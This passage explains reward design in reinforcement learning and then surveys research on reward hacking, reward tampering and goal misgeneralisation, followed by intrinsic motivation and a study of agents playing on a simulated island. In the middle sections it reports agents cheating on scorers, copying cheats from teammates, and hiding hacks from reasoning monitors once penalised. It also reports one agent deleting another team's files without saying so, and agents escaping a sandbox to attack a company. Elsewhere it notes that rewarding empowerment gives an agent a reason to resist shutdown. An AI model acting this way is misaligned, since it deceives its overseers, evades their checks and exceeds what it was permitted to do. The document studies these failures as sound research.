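Designers also decide what a reward can depend on. Singh and colleagues expected the bird to benefit from exploration, so they let the reward depend on the time since the bird last took a similar action. A search limited to hunger could not have found a reward that used this time. Bailey suggests giving agents a longer list of rewards that stay at zero until they become useful, or letting agents add new rewards when they meet something surprising. How to let agents add rewards is still an open question.

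Habitats has much more freedom because a program can combine measurements in endless ways. Even so, it prompts for simple and interesting objectives and gives examples. The cheetah examples include running backward, and a backward gallop is Bolouri and colleagues' clearest case of a behaviour that emerged without a target.

In an ecosystem without an explicit fitness function, the designer has influence through the rules for energy, death and reproduction. The resulting goals can be hard to identify. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum. The real advantage of eating could be that it starves a species competing for the same space, but someone who inspected only the reward function would miss this and might think the goal was food.

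The outer criterion also determines whether new goals are worth pursuing. Habitats keeps a reward function when its policy performs that task best, whether or not anyone benefits. A robot that drove in elaborate patterns could pass this test without picking an apple. Zhu and Van Roy found the same weakness in definitions of open-endedness based on novelty. If the owner wants useful goals, somebody has to define usefulness and include it in the criterion.

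## When the agent earns the reward without doing the job

The orchard's owner wants apples for the winter, but the robot's reward comes from a counter in its basket. The counter is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what the designer wants, and the robot can score highly on it without storing any apples. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is good, or interfere with the measurement itself.

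### Three different failures

Suppose the robot gets +1 whenever an apple drops into its basket. Finding and picking a new apple takes five steps, while lifting an apple out of the basket and dropping it back in takes two. In 100 steps, picking new apples earns 20 and repeatedly dropping the same apple earns 50. This is *reward hacking*. The robot has learned well, but from a bad reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

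In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward function is right, but the policy learns another goal that earned the same reward in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran skilfully to the end and missed it. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned identical rewards in training, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal its designers meant.

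In *reward tampering*, the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that stores the total. Suppose the robot can pick one apple per step, which at γ = 0.9 gives a return of 10. If it spends three steps prising open the counter and then makes the counter report 100 apples at every step, its return is 0.9³ × 1,000 = 729. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that the boundary is imprecise, because a reward function could forbid tampering if the effects appear in the agent's state.

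| Failure | Reward the agent gets | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | The reward function leaves out or mismeasures something |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, low in new situations | Several goals fit the training rewards equally well |
| Reward tampering | High | The agent can reach the machinery that measures its success |

A better reward function would stop the juggling, but it would not help the CoinRun agent, which needed more varied training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed throughout the level.

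### Why stronger optimisation makes hacking worse

Early in training, a proxy and the real goal usually improve together. A clumsy robot can most easily raise its apple count by picking more apples, and it is unlikely to discover juggling by accident. If one attempt in 10,000 finds juggling, a learner that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it, and one that makes 100,000 attempts almost certainly will. Juggling earns more reward than picking, so each update after that makes it more common, and further training raises the reward while the robot harvests fewer apples.

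Skalse and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which true performance first rose with the proxy reward, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of them, Pan and colleagues wrote deliberately imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising those rewards led to hacking in five. Better optimisation can also produce new behaviour. A simulated running "cheetah" learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

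A reward that omits something important can also do more damage as the agent gets better at earning it. An apple-picking robot with time to spare can be gentle with the branches and still pick just as many apples. Once it is picking as fast as it can, being gentle means picking fewer apples, so a reward that counts only apples favours breaking branches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that covers only some of what matters can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

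### What a safe proxy would have to satisfy

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward function the designer really wants, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

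Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower true value (1 against 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is safe, provided the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't, because each counted room is worth at least as much as the one ignored room.

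The proxy is no longer safe when the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and true value. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true value, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the two rankings differ, small changes in these frequencies can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this. If the set of policies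 is finite, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem shows that, in any finite environment, any narrow reward that depends only on the latest step, such as a reward for apples, can conflict with the rest of what people care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises, or use methods that don't maximise a reward. Both limits are poorly suited to an agent meant to spend years inventing its own ways to succeed.

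The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. It counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. If an ordinary robot picks 15 apples, a robot that picks 18 isn't hacking by this standard, even if it wastes some time on its counter, but the juggler is, because it picks only one.

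### How often current agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 language models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

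| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The error ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain, but they can't explain the gap between top and bottom. Some newer models cheat less than older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as its successor, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Stronger optimisation makes reward hacking worse when the reward stays the same, but developers also change their rewards and checks between versions.

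A model that rarely cheats on one set of tests may still cheat on another. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cheating here meant using a shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of its 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks, and Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of its 475.

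The wording of a task also affects whether a model takes a shortcut. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told a version of Astra that the task would evaluate its ability to play chess, and gave it access to a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it did not use the program in any of five attempts. Some behavior counted as cheating may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. The failure to disclose the program looks suspicious, but there might be no reason to mention a program that seemed to be allowed.

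### Cheating that spreads through a team

How an agent behaves alone is also a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

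When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this rise to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

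Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. The habit carried over to new problems as well. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

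Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no submission carried a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so cheating doesn't always spread.

These agents picked up the cheat from what they read, without any training that changed their networks. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, but it also gives them working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. The experiments used only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

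Agents have also cheated outside planned experiments on cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that proved theorems and shared a library. One found a flaw in the automatic grader, and its accepted proofs were stored in the library, where other agents found them. If a developer trained new models on accepted work, as Dodgson and colleagues did with storage-gathering attempts, the cheat would become part of the policy.

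### What a penalty teaches

Penalising cheating can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

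If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone reading the reasoning could still see most of the hacks, but the number of silent ones had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Cheng (2026), who quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning shows.

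A penalty applies only when a failure is detected, so it teaches the agent to avoid the kinds of failure that get detected. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the agent discusses openly and 10% of those it doesn't, and each catch subtracts 2 from the reward. Shortcuts then average −0.8 when the agent discusses them and 0.8 when it doesn't, so the agent earns the most by taking shortcuts without discussing them.

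| | Average return |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, discussed openly | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 |

The penalty removes open shortcuts, but silent ones still earn the most. Raising it above 5 would make honest work the best choice, provided the monitor never flags an honest attempt. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, no penalty solves the problem, although a better monitor would. With a penalty below 10, silent shortcuts still earn more than honest work. Above 10, honest work has a negative return, and the agent does best to attempt nothing.

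Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps the reasoning useful as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read o3-mini's reasoning, and found that this could catch far more hacking than watching actions and outputs alone. When they made the monitor part of the reward, however, heavily optimised agents kept cheating and hid their intentions. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not prevent concealment either, since Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models learned it from penalties on their final actions alone.

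An alternative is to let the model learn the cheat somewhere it can later be removed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a method called GRAFT:

1. A monitor flags attempts that contain a hack.
2. Training on flagged attempts changes only a designated set of extra parameters.
3. After training, the developers delete those parameters.

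Training doesn't reward the model for evading the monitor, so the model is less likely to learn to do it. Deleting the parameters also prevented some hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned its task. Hu and colleagues have so far tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

### Better checks, more signals and real consequences

Repairing the check removes the loophole instead of punishing agents for using it. The orchard's owner could mark each apple so that the counter registers it only once. To find where such repairs are needed, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in computer tasks, so that a program can identify any agent that uses one without a person's or a model's judgement. Admitting that a check is faulty is less effective than repairing it. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying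 fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Rubrics give an agent more requirements to satisfy, but it can still exploit whatever they omit.

Adding a second signal helps if the same trick can't fool both. If the robot's reward depends on the lower of two counts, one from the basket and one from a scale in the barn, juggling no longer works, though a basket of stones might still fool both. Human feedback can be a very efficient second signal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that keeps both explanations of its training rewards, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". The agent could show a person a picture of each outcome and learn which goal is right from a single one-bit answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected by feedback can't lead to a policy worse than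 the base policy. In Vaid's teams, where one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, one warning from an honest agent cut the number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. However, most agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward measured consequences makes some tricks pointless. An agent rewarded for filling a barn with apples, for example, gains nothing by juggling them. But this remedy has the least evidence behind it, and physical measurements have been gamed too. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit that was supposed to generate an oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Even a reward for survival, which may seem impossible to fake, went to Pong players that stalled forever. Showing an agent its results carries a separate risk. In *Greed Is Learned*,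 Che and Wu (2026) trained policies that could see a display of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The policies came to chase the displayed number at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they hadn't trained on.

### Why checking gets harder in an open-ended environment

These remedies work best when people know what success looks like. A designer can mark apples because the task is picking apples. If an agent sets itself a goal that nobody foresaw, there may be no independent measure of success, and an agent that writes its own check can make it easy to pass. New surroundings also continue to reveal differences between goals that training rewarded equally, as moving the coin did, and people can answer questions about these differences only if somebody notices them.

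Cheating is also harder to detect in long, varied work. HackBench, a test set from Meta, contains 169 records of AI agents doing research. In 41 of them the cheating occurred naturally, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted it. Yang (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the records typically have over a million characters and average 264 commands, typically only one of which is a cheat. The best of the models tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating the cheats, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. All but one of the others scored below 53. A training process that relied on such a detector would reward many of the cheats the detector missed.

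An agent with wide access can also reach systems that its designers never considered part of the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

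## Learning when the world gives no reward

The agents that looked for ways to deceive a scorer at least had one. An orchard robot exploring an unfamiliar valley may never get a reward, because nobody has decided what success there would mean. It can still learn how the valley works if its designer adds an *intrinsic reward*, which a program computes from the agent's own experience. When there is also a task, designers usually add the two together:

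reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

β sets the weight of the intrinsic part of the reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with one who does it for the grade. Although hunger comes from inside the body, they don't count it as intrinsic, because its purpose is to get food.

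### Rewards for error, novelty and progress

*Prediction error* rewards the agent for being wrong. The agent trains a model f to predict its next situation s′ from its current situation s and action a, and receives

reward = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

which is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. A robot that has never opened a gate predicts badly and earns a lot. With practice its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the robot moves on. SMiRL's reward for avoiding surprise has the opposite effect.

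*Novelty* rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. A simple version is

reward = 1 / N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to situation s so far. The first visit to a pond earns 1 and the tenth earns 0.1. Counting doesn't work with a camera, because no two views are exactly alike. *Random network distillation* uses two neural networks instead. One has fixed, random parameters and turns each view into a code. The other learns to reproduce the codes of views the agent has seen, so its error is small for familiar views and large for strange ones, and this error is the reward.

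An agent that seeks novelty can waste time on things that are new but useless, such as each new arrangement of fallen leaves. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out a less obvious failure. If the program rescales novelty within each batch of experience, some episodes will always score highly, even as the agent's behaviour becomes more uniform.

*Learning progress* rewards the agent for improving its model:

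reward = error of the old model − error of the updated model

The difference between being wrong and becoming less wrong matters most when something is impossible to predict.

### The noisy television

Suppose someone leaves a television in the valley, and its brightness is either 0 or 10 at random. The best guess is 5, which is always off by 5, so the squared error stays at 25 however long the robot watches. A nearby gate has a latch that follows a rule, and the model's error for the latch starts at 16 and halves with each try.

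| Try | Gate: prediction error | Gate: learning progress | Television: prediction error | Television: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 25 | 0 |

Over ten tries, rewarding prediction error gives the robot a total of 250 for the television and about 32 for the gate, so it watches television. Rewarding novelty works no better if the screen has many pixels, because a picture of static almost never repeats and each new one counts as a first visit. Rewarding learning progress gives about 16 for the gate and nothing for the television, because the robot's guess about the static is already as good as possible.

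With real static, the prediction error varies from picture to picture, so a lucky guess can look like progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict the model's usual error before an update. The reward is this prediction minus the updated model's actual error. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

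One test uses a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action replaces what the agent sees with random numbers. The table gives the share of positions and speeds that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
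| Prediction error for controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The learning progress method lost the least performance when noise was added, but it wasn't the best method without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between its runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards, learning progress did well within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

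The method in the last row trains a network to predict which action led from one observation to the next, so the network should ignore anything the agent can't affect, such as passing clouds. Belikov calls this an easy workaround for noise. The method probably failed here because the agent's own action turned the noise on, making it look controllable.

Rewarding learning progress also has weaknesses. A skill that improves only after long practice earns no reward at first, just like static. Once the agent has learned everything it can, the reward is zero everywhere. And a model that forgets can earn the same reward again by relearning.

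### Empowerment and the toy with many settings

*Empowerment* rewards the agent for being in control:

empowerment(s) = the largest I(A; S′ | s) among all ways of choosing an action

The mutual information I measures how much the next situation S′ depends on the action A. If a robot in an open field can move in four directions and every move succeeds, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a locked shed where it can't move, its empowerment is 0. The television's static doesn't depend on the robot's actions, so it doesn't add to the robot's empowerment.

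Looking one step ahead can miss control that takes several actions. Suppose a lamp lights only if the robot presses a button on exactly one of two turns. On average, neither turn on its own affects the lamp, so one-step empowerment is 0. The two turns together control it completely, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

A worse problem is what Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A radio with 16 stations offers 4 bits of control, twice as much as the open field, so the robot does best by staying there and turning the dial. Two agents can get stuck similarly by exchanging meaningless messages, if each answers predictably. Belikov doubts that a better reward alone can solve this, and proposes giving agents limited energy. A low battery would make their movements imprecise and so reduce their empowerment, which would give them a reason to leave the toy and recharge. This proposal has not yet been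 tested, although hunger did stop Schmidgall and Hays's Pong players from stalling.

Empowerment is also close to Turner and colleagues' measure of power. A switched-off robot has no empowerment, so rewarding empowerment gives an agent a direct reason to resist shutdown, even when it has no work to finish.

### Setting a goal and practising it

A robot driven only by curiosity loses interest in a ladder once it can predict what the ladder does, which may be long before the robot can climb it well. An agent that sets its own goals has a reason to keep practising. Aubret and colleagues define a goal as a description g, such as a position to reach, paired with a reward function that checks whether the agent has achieved it.

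The agent first needs a source of goals. It can choose situations it has already seen, or ask a language model for suggestions. It can also invent skills, as in a method called *Diversity Is All You Need*. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a random skill number z. A second network q then tries to guess the number from the situations s that the agent reaches, and the agent receives

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

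where p(z) is the probability of drawing that number. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns 3 bits if its behaviour makes the number obvious and nothing if the network can only guess at random. Each number therefore comes to stand for a different behaviour. The behaviours may not be worth much, though. Belikov describes an agent in a round field that could divide the field into wedges, one for each skill, and never go far from the centre.

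Next the agent has to choose which goal to practise. Suppose the robot has tried each of these goals 40 times.

| Goal | Success in first 20 attempts | Success in last 20 attempts | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the nearest tree | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Climb the ladder | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Catch a leaf in a gusty wind | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Jump over the barn | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A rule that selects goals of medium difficulty might choose the leaf, where success is mostly luck, while a rule based on learning progress chooses the ladder. According to *MAGELLAN* (2025), methods based on learning progress are particularly robust because they adapt to the agent's ability without needing any knowledge of the environment. But progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. At 40 attempts each, 1,000 goals would need 40,000 attempts before the robot knew what to practise. *MAGELLAN*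 addresses this by learning which goals belong together, and does about as well as an estimator that uses groups chosen by experts.

Finally, the agent practises. Its policy takes the goal as an extra input, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. Each goal's reward function supplies the reward. The agent can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot sets off for the ladder but ends up at the gate, it can store the attempt as a successful trip to the gate.

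These methods all rely on a designer's formula for inventing or choosing goals. A language model is trained on text describing thousands of human activities, so it might find things to do without such a formula.

### Thirty hours on an island

In October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT tested this in *Is this machine playing?* They built a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest platform, the Spire, was too high to jump onto. Each of 13 agents was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 running in the coding assistant Claude Code. The agent, nicknamed Eko, received text descriptions of the island and controlled a body with six commands, such as jump, pick up and throw. It also had two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

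Each agent had 30 hours, with no task or reward. The opening message was "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, a program sent "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

The agents found plenty to do, though some also spent long periods doing nothing. Eight got onto the Spire using cubes or the rock as a step, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agents bowled the rock at cubes set up as pins, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and laid out letters, mandalas and constellations. One made a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking a list of its earlier figures to avoid repeats. Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, describes an agent that lost the ring, the rock and a cube in the sea. It built a memorial from four cubes, walked to each of its points in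 turn, and stood in the middle until the session ended.

Several agents ran experiments. One noticed that throws made in mid-jump went unusually high and suspected that an object inherits the thrower's speed. It correctly predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers hadn't known was possible. An AI coding assistant had added the rule behind it when writing the island's program.

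Another agent announced 50 cycles of juggling, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been catching the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules. It found the fault in its own check when nobody was scoring it, unlike the agents in the cheating experiments, which exploited faulty checks that people had written.

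Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour meets several classical criteria for play: the agents made up their own rules, repeated activities with variations, engaged in make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake. They make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed it.

### What the agents learned

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful in the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with an hour for each goal on a fresh island. Thirteen agents with empty memory files attempted the same goals.

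| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

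Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, which nearly all the experienced agents had discovered. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8 to 2 only about 4% of the time.

The researchers then deleted particular entries from three agents' memory files, and tested each agent five times per goal with and without them.

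- Without its notes on the rock trick, one agent built two towers instead of six. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change.
- Without its notes on the jumping throw, another agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. But it put more objects there in the separate test, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.
- A third agent had wrongly noted that cubes don't stack reliably when placed and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers once this note was gone.

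These deletions are the study's strongest evidence because they show that specific notes caused specific changes in performance. They also show that mistakes can persist as long as skills. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, advised itself not to waste time on it, and never stood on a raised platform in 30 hours. But the researchers chose the three agents they edited, and the five runs retested the same set of notes.

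No group spent 30 hours on assigned practice, so the study doesn't show that choosing one's own activities is a better way to learn than being given tasks. One agent without experience discovered the rock trick during its hour of tower-building, after it had built two towers, declared the goal met, and started exploring.

### How much of this came from the set-up

The agents had some encouragement from a file describing their character, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." This description doesn't seem to have been essential, because five other agents took up a similar range of activities without it and with a much shorter prompt. But those five still had the memory files, which contain instructions to record techniques and hypotheses, along with what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. The instructions, which agents read every hour, are a fairly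 strong hint to experiment.

The model mattered as well. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, each in a different coding assistant, did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and they spent more of their time resting or editing files.

The researchers also intervened during each 30-hour run. They restarted each agent's session every hour because agents in earlier trials had become less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. With each restart, they restored the island, which brought back anything lost in the sea. An agent that fell off the edge reappeared at its starting point. Each run was therefore closer to 30 one-hour episodes, linked by notes, than to one continuous episode.

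Finally, the neural network never changed. All the learning was in text files that kept growing, and agents rarely deleted anything. The model's training data also included text about bowling, constellations and memorials, so human culture was the source of much of the variety in its behavior. The jumping throw is harder to explain this way, because it depended on a fact about this particular island.

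### Whether the agents were curious

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026 by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), argues that today's language-model agents "explore stochastically", which means that they draw varied actions at random from a fixed distribution. New observations change the text that the model reads, but the function that turns text into probabilities stays the same. Curiosity, they argue, requires more:

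1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve as it interacts with the environment.
3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context, the text it can currently read.
5. In open-ended settings, the agent also decides for itself what to investigate.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions inside the environments of standard tests. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, agents using the open model gpt-oss-120b saw a command described as returning the full solution in 97.5% of attempts but used it in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason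 on Terminal-Bench raised the rate at which it opened or ran the file from 11% to 37%. In a separate test on software repairs, giving agents a file-editing tool lowered the rate.

Training on a narrow set of tasks also made agents less responsive. A model trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on the first attempt than one trained on varied command-line tasks (44.2% versus 34.5%), but it used the planted solution less and solved slightly fewer tasks when given ten attempts. This resembles the narrowing that reinforcement learning caused in mathematics.

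However, an agent might avoid a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating. The experiment can't distinguish this from a lack of curiosity. An unexpected clue that the agent was clearly allowed to use would be a fairer test.

A fixed function can behave very differently as its notes improve, so the claim that the model is fixed is also less decisive than it sounds. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, and say that WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses without changing its network, meets the first four conditions. They object that most agents with memory have nothing that scores predictions, so the agents can't choose actions by how much they expect to learn.

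The position paper doesn't discuss the island agents, but its conditions can be applied to them. The agents chose what to investigate. Their knowledge survived hourly restarts and disappeared when the researchers deleted it, which is close to the paper's test for the fourth condition, although the researchers measured task scores instead of predictions. Some agents made predictions, but nobody scored them systematically. The third condition is the main point of dispute, since an agent might try the falling throw to learn from the result, or because experiments usually come next in stories about a clever castaway.

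A test of the third condition could put three identical-looking boxes on the island, each of which flashes red or green when a cube hits it. The first always flashes green. The second follows a hidden rule, such as red for throws from the north and green for all others. The third is random. The boxes have no other use, and the researchers shuffle them for each agent. Before every throw, the agent states how likely it thinks green is, and the researchers score its prediction.

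| Kind of agent | Where its throws should go |
|---|---|
| Curious about what it can learn | Mostly to the second box until it can predict the flashes, then elsewhere |
| Drawn to surprise | To the third box, indefinitely |
| Sampling from fixed habits | To all three, regardless of what is left to learn |

Two controls would make the result more convincing. First, a second agent could see the results of an equal number of throws that a program chose at random. If the first agent's predictions improved faster, its choices were more informative than random ones. Second, Amayuelas and colleagues propose checking that the preference for informative actions disappears when the signal behind it is removed. A language model has no separate curiosity signal to remove, so the researchers could instead write the second box's rule into some agents' notes beforehand. Those agents would have nothing left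 to learn from the box and should lose interest in it.

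## New tasks, new worlds and tests in unfamiliar ones

A curious agent can run out of things to learn. Once the orchard robot has mastered its valley, it needs a harder one to keep learning. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that automatically produce new problems of about the right difficulty.

### Opponents that improve together

The oldest method is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Its opponent always matches its skill, so the agent wins about half its games however good it gets. Samuel's checkers program and AlphaZero both learned this way.

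An agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that plays against its most recent copy can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning after every change. Designers often prevent this by keeping old versions of the agent and having the new one play against all of them.

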